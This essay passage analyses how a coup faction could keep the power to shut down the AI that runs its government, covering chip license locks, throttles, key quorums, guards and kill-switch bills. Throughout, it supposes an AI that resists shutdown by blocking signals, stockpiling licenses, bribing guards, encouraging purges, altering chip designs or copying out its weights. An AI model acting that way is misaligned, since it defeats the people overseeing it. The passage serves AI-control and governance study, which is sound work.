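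A faction that couldn't switch a site off could still try to wreck it, and armed forces have now damaged working data centers. On March 1, 2026, during Iran's retaliation for US and Israeli attacks, drones hit facilities in the Gulf run by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The company confirmed that drones had directly struck two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

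According to the AWS status page, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, the fire department shut off power to the first site and its generators while it fought the fire. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. This is about as close as public events have come to the shutdown the faction has in mind, because outsiders cut both the grid supply and the backup, and the owner couldn't restart without their consent. But the company's staff had good reason to help them, and no AI was trying to keep the building running.

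The strikes also tested how well a service survives the loss of a building. AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of one or more data centers, so customers who spread their work across zones can keep running if one fails. By March 2 two zones in the Emirates had no power, as bne IntelliNews reported in *Amazon Web Services faces power outages in UAE and Bahrain* (2026), and customers there and in Bahrain had outages. An AI partner spread over three sites would be protected in the same way, so the faction would have to hit all three at nearly the same time to stop it.

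Recovery was slow. The AWS statement in Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War* lists structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, and the company expected repairs to take a long time. Losing a data center can also badly disrupt a government. A battery fire at a South Korean government data center in September 2025 took more than 600 public systems offline, and officials needed weeks to restore them.

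The faction can cut power to a data center for an hour, get what it wants from the AI partner and then restore power. An air strike is a different kind of threat because it may leave the site unusable for months, both for this AI and for any replacement.

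## Off-switches and throttles built into AI chips

A breaker or a software halt has to work at the moment the faction wants to stop its AI partner. Chip designers could instead build a chip that stops by itself unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. The twelve people could then shut the AI down by withholding a renewal, without having to reach a breaker.

An off-switch or throttle built into an AI chip would be a hardware-enabled mechanism. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use this term for functions embedded in AI hardware that serve a policy goal, such as reporting a chip's location or limiting what it can compute. Some of these functions need new circuits, while others could be added by updating the firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. In an early version of the idea,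 the American think tank CNAS (2024) proposed "operating licenses" that a chip's manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, much like the product licenses that unlock commercial software.

### Why the permission has to expire

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes a deadman's switch that lets a chip run only while it has recent authorization, like the pedal that stops a train if the driver lets go. His design doesn't depend on sending an "off" signal, because nobody can reliably send one to a chip in an unknown place if its owner has shielded it and kept it off the internet.

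The faction knows where its chips are, but it has a similar problem if the AI partner runs the networks at the three sites, because the AI could block an "off" signal and the chips would keep running. If the chips instead needed regular license renewals, they would stop when a renewal didn't arrive, so the AI couldn't keep itself running by blocking messages.

Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a minor job that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or sending data in the right direction. Every block goes through the same steps:

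1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the block refuses to do its job.
2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the key holder, meaning whoever controls the secret key that signs licenses.
3. If the key holder approves, it uses the secret key to sign a license for that nonce and sends the license back.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, raises the allowance by a set amount.
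5. The allowance drops by one for each operation that the block lets through. At zero, the block halts its job until another license arrives.

The block checks signatures with a public key that the manufacturer wires into the circuit. This key can confirm a signature but can't produce one, so the chip contains no secret that a thief could copy. The nonce prevents anyone from using a license twice, because an old license carries the wrong number. Petrie estimates that a new 128-bit nonce has about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching one from any of 36 trillion earlier licenses.

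The blocks take up very little space. Petrie estimates that each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, of which roughly 36,000 are in the signature-checking circuit (9,000 logic gates at four transistors each). An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the chip. Having so many blocks makes the lock stronger, because anyone who wanted to run the chip without a license would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits they control.

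For the faction, this would fix the main weakness of a software halt like OpenAI's Control Room, which relies on an inference engine that the AI partner might maintain. Even if the AI carried every nonce and license over its own network, it couldn't forge a signature, and it couldn't rewrite the check, because the check is built into the silicon. These chips would come close to meeting the independence condition, provided the AI had no influence over the key holder or the chips' manufacture.

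### Slowing the chips instead of stopping them

Petrie's design is a form of offline licensing, which O'Gara and colleagues divide into three parts: a license that permits a certain amount of work, a meter that tracks the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the license runs out. The chip can check its license without an internet connection, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that someone could deliver renewals by hand.

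*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a licensing scheme from the research organization RAND in which a GPU with an expired license falls back to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has sold comparable licenses through its Intel On Demand program, in which customers paid to unlock features already present in their processors.

A cut to 1% would leave the faction's 300,000 chips with the computing power of 3,000. By the Forethought figures, the AI workforce, which is between 2,400 and 24 million workers at full power, would shrink to between 24 and 240,000. Twenty-four workers couldn't run a country, but 240,000 could still do a great deal of planning and hacking. At the high end of the range, an expired license would therefore severely throttle the AI workforce without shutting it off.

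Ma, Forzani and colleagues note that existing hardware proposals mostly either let a chip run or stop it entirely. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a July 2026 study from Princeton University, they looked for ways to slow a running AI by restricting how quickly a GPU's calculating units can get data from memory.

The researchers used a simulator to model an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip than the H100. They ran the calculations that dominate prefill, when a language model processes the prompt, and decode, when it generates the answer. Then they cut one memory resource at a time to an eighth of its normal level, or made delays eight times longer, and measured how much performance fell. They picked four of the roughly ten controls they tried.

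| Control | What it restricts | Performance lost in prefill | Performance lost in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | How much data the chip keeps in the fast memory that its cores share | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay | How soon that memory answers a request | 3% | 80% |
| Cache bandwidth | How often it can send an answer | 66% | 19% |
| Local memory access | How many sections of a core's own memory can work at once | 63% | 17% |

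None of the four controls slows both phases severely, so the operator would need to use at least two together. Each needs about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits or fewer, which is negligible on a GPU. Six other programs, including graphics and scientific ones, mostly lost much less speed than the language models did, so the faction could slow its AI partner without crippling everything else on the same chips.

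The throttles also work quickly. In the prefill tests, performance settled at its new level within about 5,000 clock cycles for local memory access and about 80,000 for cache size. At the A100's 1,410 million cycles per second, that is between 4 and 57 millionths of a second. (The paper gives roughly 50 milliseconds for the slower one, which looks like a slip for microseconds.)

With an 80% cut, the AI would need five days to do a day's work. Ma and colleagues argue that it couldn't recover much of the lost speed by rewriting its software, because the programs they tested already adapt to the memory available. It could switch to a smaller, weaker model, which they count as a success for the throttle. But the throttle would barely slow copying the weights to another site, which depends more on storage and network links than on the GPU's calculations.

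Ma and colleagues leave open who detects trouble and who triggers the throttle. A detector on the chip would depend on progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Otherwise, a trusted authority outside the chip would have to send a signed command. Detecting trouble and deciding to act will probably take far longer than the throttling. OpenAI's staff took two and a half hours to stop their escaped agent, and a throttle that acted in microseconds would have saved almost no time unless they had also decided faster to use it.

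Forzani, one of the study's four authors, designed a possible trigger in a senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026). It is a circuit that disables or slows a GPU when it receives an authenticated command from an outside monitor. Forzani tested it on two small GPUs described in code. The circuit takes about 1,376 clock cycles to authenticate a command and would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. However, it works only if the command reaches the chip, the same problem that led Petrie to expiring permission. A faction that used such a trigger would therefore want expiring licenses as well.

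### How long a license should last

Suppose the faction issues three-day licenses to all its chips at noon on Monday. At ten past one it discovers that the AI has been hiding something, and it decides not to renew them. The chips keep running until noon on Thursday, so if the AI learns of the decision straight away, it has almost 71 hours' warning. A full load of diesel would give it 48 hours after a grid cut. With one-hour licenses renewed on the hour, the chips would stop at two o'clock that same Monday.

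With one-hour licenses, any network fault that blocks a renewal shuts down the chips. If one renewal in a thousand failed, this would happen about nine times a year, compared with about once every eight years for three-day licenses. Under one-hour licenses, a six-hour outage like Facebook's in 2021 would stop the chips at all three of the faction's sites, along with most of the government's office work. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communications or send licenses by satellite or courier. O'Gara and colleagues treat the right amount of work per license as an open question.

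Nvidia already sets such periods in its commercial software for sharing a GPU among several virtual machines. According to NVIDIA's *Licensing* page, a machine that starts without a license runs at full capability for 20 minutes and then drops to an idle level. A licensed machine that loses contact with the license server gets seven days by default. That suits a company that wants to be paid without interrupting its customers, but it would be far too long for the faction. Nvidia also enforces the rule in software, so it wouldn't bind an AI that administered the machines.

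The faction could give less warning by keeping its decision secret until the licenses were about to run out. With three-day licenses, it would have to wait a day and a half on average, but the AI would learn nothing until a renewal failed to arrive. This suits a planned shutdown better than an emergency. The faction would also have to hide its decision from a system that does most of its office work.

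Staggered licenses would reduce the harm from a single missed renewal. If a third of the chips were due for renewal each day, one failed delivery would stop only that third. Refusing to renew any licenses would then work as a throttle, cutting the AI's compute by a third of its original level each day, until none was left on the third day. The AI would also learn from the first shutdowns that the remaining chips were going to stop.

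How long a license lasts also depends on what the meter counts. Petrie's 2025 design deducts from the allowance with each operation, so a three-day license covers three days of work at full speed. Like the diesel at the faction's sites, it would last about 30 days if the AI did a tenth as much work. An earlier design of his counts clock cycles, which follow running time more closely and would therefore better suit a faction that wanted a firm deadline. His example is a license for 10¹⁵ cycles, or roughly a week on an H100.

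Because the allowance in Petrie's design starts at zero, a chip that loses power also loses any allowance its blocks had left. It would need a new license to run again, even if a machine closed the breaker. This avoids much of the trade-off, since the faction could issue three-day licenses for reliability and still cancel them at any moment with a brief power cut. Cutting the grid supply wouldn't work at a site with batteries and generators, but interrupting power between the batteries and the racks for a few seconds would. The faction would still need someone it trusted at the breakers, and an accidental power loss would also leave every chip waiting for a license.

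Each security block needs its own license, so with 1,000 blocks on each of 300,000 chips, a full renewal would require 300 million signatures. That is about 1,200 a second for three-day licenses and 83,000 a second for hourly ones. No person could review the requests individually, so a machine would have to sign them, and the faction would decide only whether to leave that machine on. This is convenient for a small group, because it could keep the off-switch for all three sites in a single locked room, but control of the chips would then depend on who held the signing key.

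### How near these designs are to working chips

Ansari reviewed the published proposals for controlling AI through hardware and sorted them into 20 mechanisms, grouped by whether they monitor computing, verify claims about it or enforce rules. He rated each mechanism "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Monitoring a site's electricity use is deployable now, at least as a rough guide to how much computing it does. Off-switches embedded in chips fall under "requires R&D", which means they are technically plausible but nobody has a working prototype.

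Ansari relies on an earlier estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that another 4 years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. That adds up to 5.5 to 8 years. AI help with engineering may shorten the development stage, but it would do less to speed up the second stage, which depends on factories and on how quickly owners replace equipment.

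Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a security block. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting such circuits takes extra area, power and design effort, and he thinks Petrie's figure leaves little room for this. His objection seems to be more about the resources the blocks would need than whether they could be built. If each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 of them would take up 2.5% of an H100. That is noticeable, but a government that wanted the feature could accept it. Designers could also use fewer blocks.

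He acknowledges that his ratings are one researcher's judgment of the open literature, and classified or proprietary work may be further along. He finished the review in April 2026, before the Princeton throttling study came out. That study changes little for the faction, because a simulation of an A100 and a kill switch tested on small GPU designs are both some way from a chip that could be mass-produced.

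### Locks designed to keep outsiders from using chips

Most of this work is about people who have chips they shouldn't have. The main opponent in Petrie's 2025 paper is a secret private project, with perhaps a billion dollars, that tries to unlock 10,000 or more chips. He also considers hostile states. O'Gara and colleagues point out that these mechanisms have to guard against possible attacks by users, whom chip security has traditionally protected. In both cases, a regulator or manufacturer is defending against whoever holds the hardware.

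American legislation has a similar focus. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering for its annual defense bill in November 2026, would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are, to keep smugglers from taking them to China. A cosponsor said Nvidia staff told him the company could meet the requirement, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Periodic on-site audits can count as a security mechanism under the bill, as Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), so some chips might comply without new circuitry. The bipartisan kill-switch bill that James describes in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (2026) applies to models that cost at least $100 million to train, not to chips.

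*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends a stricter rule, under which new chips would have to prove their location to function. This would be an effective way to disable smuggled chips, but it would not help the faction check its AI partner, because chips that never left their racks would pass every location check.

The faction has the chips in its own data centers and wants an off-switch to guard against the AI running on them, which also helps run the buildings. Ma and colleagues consider the most similar situation. They assume that the opponent may be an advanced AI with broad access to the machine's software, possibly working with a person who has physical access to the chip, but that neither can alter the circuits inside it.

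It is fairly safe to assume that no one will physically modify the chips already in the racks. Ansari argues that even a state couldn't afford to modify thousands of chips one by one. But the faction has less reason to be confident of this than a regulator would, because the AI directs most of the faction's repair machines, which handle the hardware every day and could modify chips at little expense.

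Proposals for these mechanisms also focus mostly on training. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include offline licensing in a proposed "Pause Button" that would prevent anyone from training AI systems above a certain size. Ansari finds almost nothing in the literature about governing inference, the running of trained models. A cap on training would not affect the faction's partner, which is already trained, so the faction would need a license that covered every kind of computation. Even that would stop only the data centers. CNAS recommends these mechanisms mainly for specialized data-center chips, and the police robots' onboard chips are a different kind.

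### Adding the lock after the seizure

The faction's 300,000 chips probably wouldn't have off-switches. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs have no kill switches and shouldn't have any. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that existing data-center chips will stay in use for a long time even if governments require new ones to have such controls.

If every new AI chip had an off-switch from now on, older chips would eventually provide only a small share of the world's computing power. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that rate continued, chips without an off-switch would provide only about 4% of the total after four years. But if the regime can't buy new chips because foreign suppliers refuse to deal with it, none of its chips would have an off-switch.

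A firmware update might add licensing to existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes how. Each time the updated chip started, it would look for an unused license, record the license's number to prevent reuse, count down the permitted clock cycles and then halt. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has the security features this needs, although it isn't clear how much protected memory is free for recording used licenses. Petrie estimated three months for a first version and six for a more robust one, and thought that in the best case chips could have the update within a year.

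A year is a long time for a new regime to wait, and the AI would be running throughout. The AI would also be the obvious choice to write the firmware, since the twelve people would probably include few chip engineers. If the AI wrote it, they would need someone else to check that the lock had no exceptions.

The faction would also need the manufacturer's help. A chip with these protections accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so Nvidia would have to produce or approve an update for a group that had just overthrown the government. If Nvidia refused, the faction could ask its AI partner to find a way around the signature check, but an AI that could install unauthorized firmware could presumably also remove it.

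Even a properly signed update would be weaker than Petrie's later design, because it would rely on a few existing security features rather than thousands of separate circuits. It would also let chips store licenses, and Petrie warns that owners could stockpile them to keep their chips running after renewals stopped. He suggests that the key holder issue a chip more licenses only after it sends a signed report showing that it has used its old ones. The faction would have to require these reports from the start, because requiring them later would not remove the licenses the AI had already stockpiled.

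### When the AI designs the next chips

New chips could have the lock built into their circuits, but the AI partner might design those chips. Google has already used AI to arrange components on several generations of its AI chips. A regime that had handed weapons design to its AI would probably hand over chip design too, especially if the AI could design faster chips than human engineers could.

Petrie's list of threats includes someone who tampers with a chip during design or manufacture. Ansari considers this the most serious danger from a hostile state, because a single change to the design reaches every chip in a production run. Neither is writing about an AI that designs its own hardware, but an AI partner put in charge of chip design would have the access they worry about. Ma and colleagues assume that the AI can't alter the circuits, and that assumption would no longer hold.

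Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. If every chip had the flaw, inspectors would need only one, and if only 1% had it, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Recognizing the flaw among 80 billion transistors would be much harder than obtaining a flawed chip. The inspectors would need software to compare the photographs with the design, and they would have to understand the design well enough to know it was sound. If the AI partner were the best tool for either task, the audit would depend on the honesty of the system it was meant to check.

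The faction could avoid some of this by having a factory keep making a chip that human engineers had finished and checked before the coup, and by comparing samples with the original drawings. It would give up any later improvements in speed, and it would need access to a factory. Ansari notes that TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate the manufacture of advanced chips, so for a mid-sized country the factory would very likely be abroad.

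The most trustworthy lock would be one that others had built into the chips before the faction captured them, since the AI partner would have had no part in making it. But the manufacturer would have wired in the public key of a regulator or a group of governments, and the faction couldn't replace it with its own. Unless the faction had also captured the matching secret key, outsiders would decide whether its AI could run and could stop all of the regime's compute by declining to renew the licenses.

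## Key holders, guards and operators who would have to carry out the order

Even the best switch works only if people carry out the order to use it, whether by opening breakers or by refusing to sign chip licenses. A group that has just overthrown a government has special reasons to doubt that these people would obey.

Finnveden, a research analyst at Redwood Research, argues that a coup leader can't easily use people to check the AI because most of them oppose the plan. This is most convincing before and during the coup, when a single informer could end the plot. A year later there is no plot left to expose, so the twelve can recruit openly, and if Singh is right that soldiers join whoever seems to be winning, they will have plenty of applicants. But these recruits will have joined because the faction looked strong, and an order to shut down the AI would be a clear sign of trouble. A guard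 who joined because he expected the faction to beat the old government might then wonder whether it would beat the AI.

Checking an AI also involves two jobs that need different people: supervising it and shutting it off. Supervisors have to understand what the AI is doing, which might take hundreds of experts. Finnveden doubts that AI assistants would make up for a shortage of experts. In a separate comment, he suggests that people and AI have done well together in supervision experiments because their skills were complementary, and he sees no reason to expect such a large boost once AI is broadly more competent than people. Opening a breaker takes much less skill, so the faction's staff might be able to stop the AI even if they are poor judges of when to do so.

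They wouldn't have to like the regime to carry out the order. Someone who hated the twelve might gladly turn off their AI, but he might also do it without waiting for the order. Nuclear planners call this the always/never problem, because a weapon must always work when the right person orders it and never otherwise. The obedience condition covers only the "always" half, but a faction that runs its government on these machines also needs people who won't shut them down without an order.

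### How few people would be enough

The faction might need four people on duty to stop one site within minutes: one at the batteries, one at the generators, one at the gate, and one to receive the order and check that it is real. Keeping one post filled for all 168 hours of the week takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or about five with holidays and illness. Four posts at each of three sites therefore need about 60 people, the size of the whole human staff in the invented case.

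Chips that need licenses would greatly reduce the number of people needed. If one machine signs the licenses for all three sites, two people on duty beside it could turn the machine off, and ten could keep both posts filled. The faction would still want people at the breakers in case the chips' locks failed.

Even a very unpopular regime could find 60 supporters. In a country of 20 million, if 95% of people opposed the coup, a million would not oppose it. Identifying the loyal ones is harder. If a tenth of applicants are loyal, and a background check passes 90% of the loyal ones and 10% of the others, half of those who pass will be disloyal. A second check, equally accurate and statistically independent of the first, would raise the loyal share to 90% among those who pass both.

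The AI partner would be the natural choice to run these checks, since it already does most of the government's office work. It could then favor applicants with debts or secrets that it might use later. The twelve would do better to choose people they had known for years, and each would need to name only five.

The odds of a successful shutdown also depend on how the faction divides the work. If four people must all act and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the shutdown succeeds 66% of the time. If any one of the four can stop the site alone, it succeeds 99.99% of the time, provided their failures are independent. But then any one of them can also stop the site without an order, by mistake or in anger, which is the "never" half of the problem.

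Rulers have long depended on small guard units chosen for loyalty. In about 988 the Byzantine emperor Basil II, who distrusted his own troops, took in about 6,000 warriors from Kievan Rus. Their successors, the Varangian Guard, protected emperors for centuries. As foreigners, they had few local ties and owed their position to the emperor. Rome's Praetorian Guard is the standard example of guards turning on their ruler. In 193 its soldiers murdered one emperor and sold the throne to Didius Julianus, who promised each man 25,000 sesterces.

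An AI partner could make a similar offer, especially if it also ran the treasury. It would probably be very persuasive, and it would know a lot about each guard. The faction could reduce the risk by keeping its sixty staff off the AI's messaging and payroll systems and paying them in person.

Careful selection doesn't guarantee obedience either. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow planned to use the KGB's elite Alpha Group to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused and the coup collapsed. But the officers would have had to fire on a crowd. Turning off a computer hurts nobody directly and can be reversed, so the faction's technicians would have less reason to refuse.

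### Custody of the signing keys

Licensed chips shift much of this problem to the key holder. Petrie lists theft of the signing key as an attack that would bypass the off-switch completely, because the thief could produce unlimited valid licenses. He recommends keeping the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without revealing the key. But the AI doesn't need a copy of the key if it can get the device to keep signing licenses.

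A single key holder is simple to arrange but easy to attack. The AI's police robots or a rival within the faction could force him to sign. Someone could also deceive him with a faked call. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were AI-generated fakes. A key holder who takes orders from the leader by telephone could be fooled the same way, so the faction would need to use code words on paper or give orders in person.

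The AI might not have to fake an order. If the key holder has been told to keep signing until he hears otherwise, the AI only has to keep the order to stop from reaching him. The faction could reverse this rule, as expiring licenses do for chips, by telling him to turn off the device unless one of the twelve leaders visits him every Monday. Blocking messages or killing the leaders would then stop the AI, but so would a harmless absence, such as all twelve having flu in the same week.

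The death of a lone key holder could be worse, because if nobody else can use the key, the chips stop permanently when their licenses run out. Petrie therefore recommends encrypted backups in several places, though each one gives a thief another target. He also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips. If each of the faction's sites had its own key, one theft would free 100,000 chips instead of 300,000.

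Petrie's other defense against theft is a quorum, in which several people must cooperate to use the key. Say each of the twelve holds a share. After they have agreed to stop the AI, each has a 10% chance of signing for it anyway, through bribery, threats or deception. On an ordinary day, each has a 10% chance of being absent or refusing to sign. If these failures are statistically independent, the odds are:

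| Signatures needed to renew | Chance the AI gets its renewal after the faction decides to stop it | Chance that an ordinary renewal fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 72% | About 1 in a trillion |
| 7 of 12 | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 1,800 |
| 12 of 12 | About 1 in a trillion | 72% |

Requiring all twelve signatures protects best against theft, but it also gives every member a veto over the whole government's computing. A member who wanted a ministry could refuse to sign until he got it. Requiring seven of twelve looks like a good compromise, but the risk is higher than 1 in 20,000 because one convincing false report could persuade all twelve at once.

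The effect of requiring all twelve members to sign also depends on whether they are renewing the AI's permission to run or ordering a shutdown. The AI would have to win over all twelve to get each renewal, but only one to block a shutdown, even if the other eleven had turned against it. A faction that required unanimity for a shutdown because it was such a serious step would have made the AI much harder to shut down.

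Quorums also work badly when members are purged. Three of the Soviet Union's five marshals died in Stalin's purges of the late 1930s. If Stalin had given the marshals a key that needed three signatures, the two survivors couldn't have used it. A faction with a seven-of-twelve rule could lose five members and still run the chips, but losing a sixth along with his share would disable them for good. Cryptographic methods can issue new shares of the same key, but only if enough of the current holders take part. Former members who kept their old shares might still be able to combine them.

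The AI partner could encourage such a purge. If it handled the leader's surveillance, it could supply real or invented evidence against the members most willing to turn it off. If the leader responded by collecting every share himself, he would be safer from his colleagues, but the AI would have only one person to deceive.

### Keys that belong to someone else

If the chips came with built-in locks, the faction might not have the key. Petrie leaves open who should authorize their use, but he mentions domestic regulators and countries that have joined an international agreement. The faction's position would differ in each case.

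A regulator in the faction's own country would be the easiest key holder to take over. The twelve could capture the building and the signing device on the first day, but they would probably also need access cards and PINs from officials, who might have fled or wiped the device. A chipmaker that held the key would most likely be abroad. A faction that had seized the United States could pressure Nvidia, but one in a mid-sized country couldn't. If an international agreement required signatures from five of nine governments, the faction would inherit one share at most, and the other governments could run the system without it.

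In an emergency, the twelve could still ask a foreign key holder to let the licenses lapse, and a government that disliked the coup would probably be glad to. Getting the licenses back would be harder, so the faction might be able to shut the AI down this way only once. The arrangement also gives the AI a reason to please the foreign government instead of the faction. The AI might offer to remove the twelve in return for its licenses.

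### Locks on nuclear weapons in allied countries

The nearest working example of this division of control comes from nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the United States placed nuclear weapons with NATO allies, some on aircraft that allied pilots would fly. Around 1960, inspectors found German and Turkish pilots sitting in planes loaded with operational bombs. The only sign of American control was a teenage sentry with a carbine. When one of the inspectors, the physicist Harold Agnew, asked the sentry what he would do if a pilot tried to take off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

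The American answer was the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that stops anyone from arming a weapon without a code. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says President Kennedy halted shipments of nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to install PALs. One stated aim was to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon". The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (June 1962) committed the government to buying PALs for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

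Later PALs disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Designers buried these locks deep inside the weapon so that an attempt to bypass them would ruin it. This is encouraging for the faction because, for decades, one partner has controlled the use of weapons that another could physically reach, and there is no known case of anyone defeating the locks.

Such locks can also take years to get into use. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two allies, apparently Greece and Turkey, the US defense secretary learned that many of the smaller American nuclear weapons in the region still had no PALs. Installation took another two years and finished 14 years after Kennedy's decision. At missile silos in the United States, the unlock code was reportedly eight zeros. The officers responsible seem to have worried more about missiles failing to launch when ordered than about an unauthorized launch.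 A faction that needed its AI every day would be similarly tempted to put availability ahead of control.

The July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey came close to some of these weapons. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016) cites unofficial reports that the United States kept about 50 bombs at Incirlik, an air base in the south of the country. The base was an operational center of the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America’s nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016). *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016) reports that a tanker aircraft from Incirlik refueled the jets that bombed the Turkish parliament, and that the base's Turkish commander asked the Americans for asylum. They refused, and the Turkish authorities arrested him.

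The government also cut outside power to the base for almost a week, but American facilities there kept working on their own supply. The bombs were in underground vaults guarded by American troops. As far as anyone has reported, nobody tried to take the bombs, so the locks at Incirlik weren't tested. Woolf explains that the locks and vaults are meant to delay an intruder while those troops regain control, and that some people think a determined group with inside help could eventually disable a PAL.

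If its police are robots that take orders from the AI partner, the faction might have nobody to send to retake a data center during that delay.

Unlike a bomb, an AI partner might also talk to its guards, learn their habits and look for flaws in its lock. It might even design the lock, whereas the United States didn't ask its allies to design the PALs. A PAL stays locked for years and opens only for a war, while the AI's chips would be unlocked most of the time, under licenses the faction renewed every few days. The AI would therefore have many chances to interfere with a process that had become routine.

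The US armed forces resisted PALs at first but came to accept them, partly because locked weapons could safely go to more places. The faction might likewise replace its human guards once it trusted the locks on its chips, but then nobody would be at the breakers if the locks failed.

### The legal power to order a shutdown

A law can settle who has the right to give the order. In the United States, the main proposal is H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. It isn't law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. If it doesn't pass by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

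Developers of the most powerful models currently have no legal duty to keep a working means of shutting them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill, introduced in the U.S. Congress, would require this and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop its AI after a "covered incident". These incidents include an AI sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its intentions from a monitoring system, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behavior.

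The company would have to obey even while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. The department would also have to check for itself that the system had stopped, for example through an audit or an inspection. A faction would have reason to copy this check, since its own AI partner might report a shutdown that hadn't happened.

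The government's June 2026 order against two Claude models is some evidence that companies obey orders they think are wrong. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The company disagreed but complied. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that both models were offline late that evening, so compliance took less than seven hours. The government did this without a kill-switch law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export-control law, which officials had never used so broadly, as the most likely authority.

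Anthropic had courts it could appeal to and a business to protect, and no AI was working against the order. A faction can't count on the same conditions after a coup. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that even the proposed law would rely on the cooperation of private companies.

The bill probably wouldn't cover the faction's AI. It applies to companies that offer a system to outside customers and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A government that ran its own AI for its own use would meet neither condition. The faction could rewrite the law, but that would give it only nominal control, which it already has.

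A kill-switch law could still help the faction, which might capture the shutdown systems that companies had built to comply with it and the staff they had trained to use them. But the law could also help the faction's opponents during the coup. An official of the old government could order the data centers to stop the faction's AI, and employees loyal to the constitution would have a legal reason to obey. The law would probably help those officials on the first day more than it would help the faction a year later.

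### Robots at the gate

The faction could avoid depending on human guards by automating security, as data centers have already begun to do. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) reports strong demand for Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics that costs between $175,000 and $300,000. The company estimates that Spot pays for itself within two years. If keeping one guard post staffed takes five people paid $50,000 each, the post costs $250,000 a year, so the estimate is plausible even if a robot takes over only part of a guard's work.

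These robots patrol, film, raise alerts, and look for leaks and other hazards. In the jobs Boston Dynamics describes, they assist human guards, who still have to decide what to do about an intruder. The robots can't stop a technician from opening a breaker. But if the AI partner runs them, it will know the technician is coming and can choose what the human guards see on their screens.

Doors are a more serious problem because in many buildings software decides whose pass opens which door, and in the invented case the AI runs that software. It could cancel the passes of everyone the faction sent. Cutting the power might not help, since some electric locks stay locked from the outside when they lose power. If the technicians needed 20 minutes to cut through a steel door, the AI might send out a full copy of its weights before they got in. Ordinary metal keys would solve most of the problem,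 as long as the locks accept them and the faction keeps the keys.

Robots that use force would remove the human guard's choice. Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots. Another manufacturer, Ghost Robotics, had already let a partner company display one of its four-legged robots with a rifle on its back. Nothing in Angelo's account suggests that armed robots guard the data centers, but the faction already has an automated police force that could do so.

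If armed robots controlled by the AI guarded the gate, the loyalty of the sixty staff would matter much less, because they would have to get past the robots to shut the AI down. Even if they reached the breakers and cut the power, they might have to defend the breakers. The robots have their own chips, so they could keep following an order to retake the building after the AI was shut down.

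## How long AI hardware would keep running without human workers

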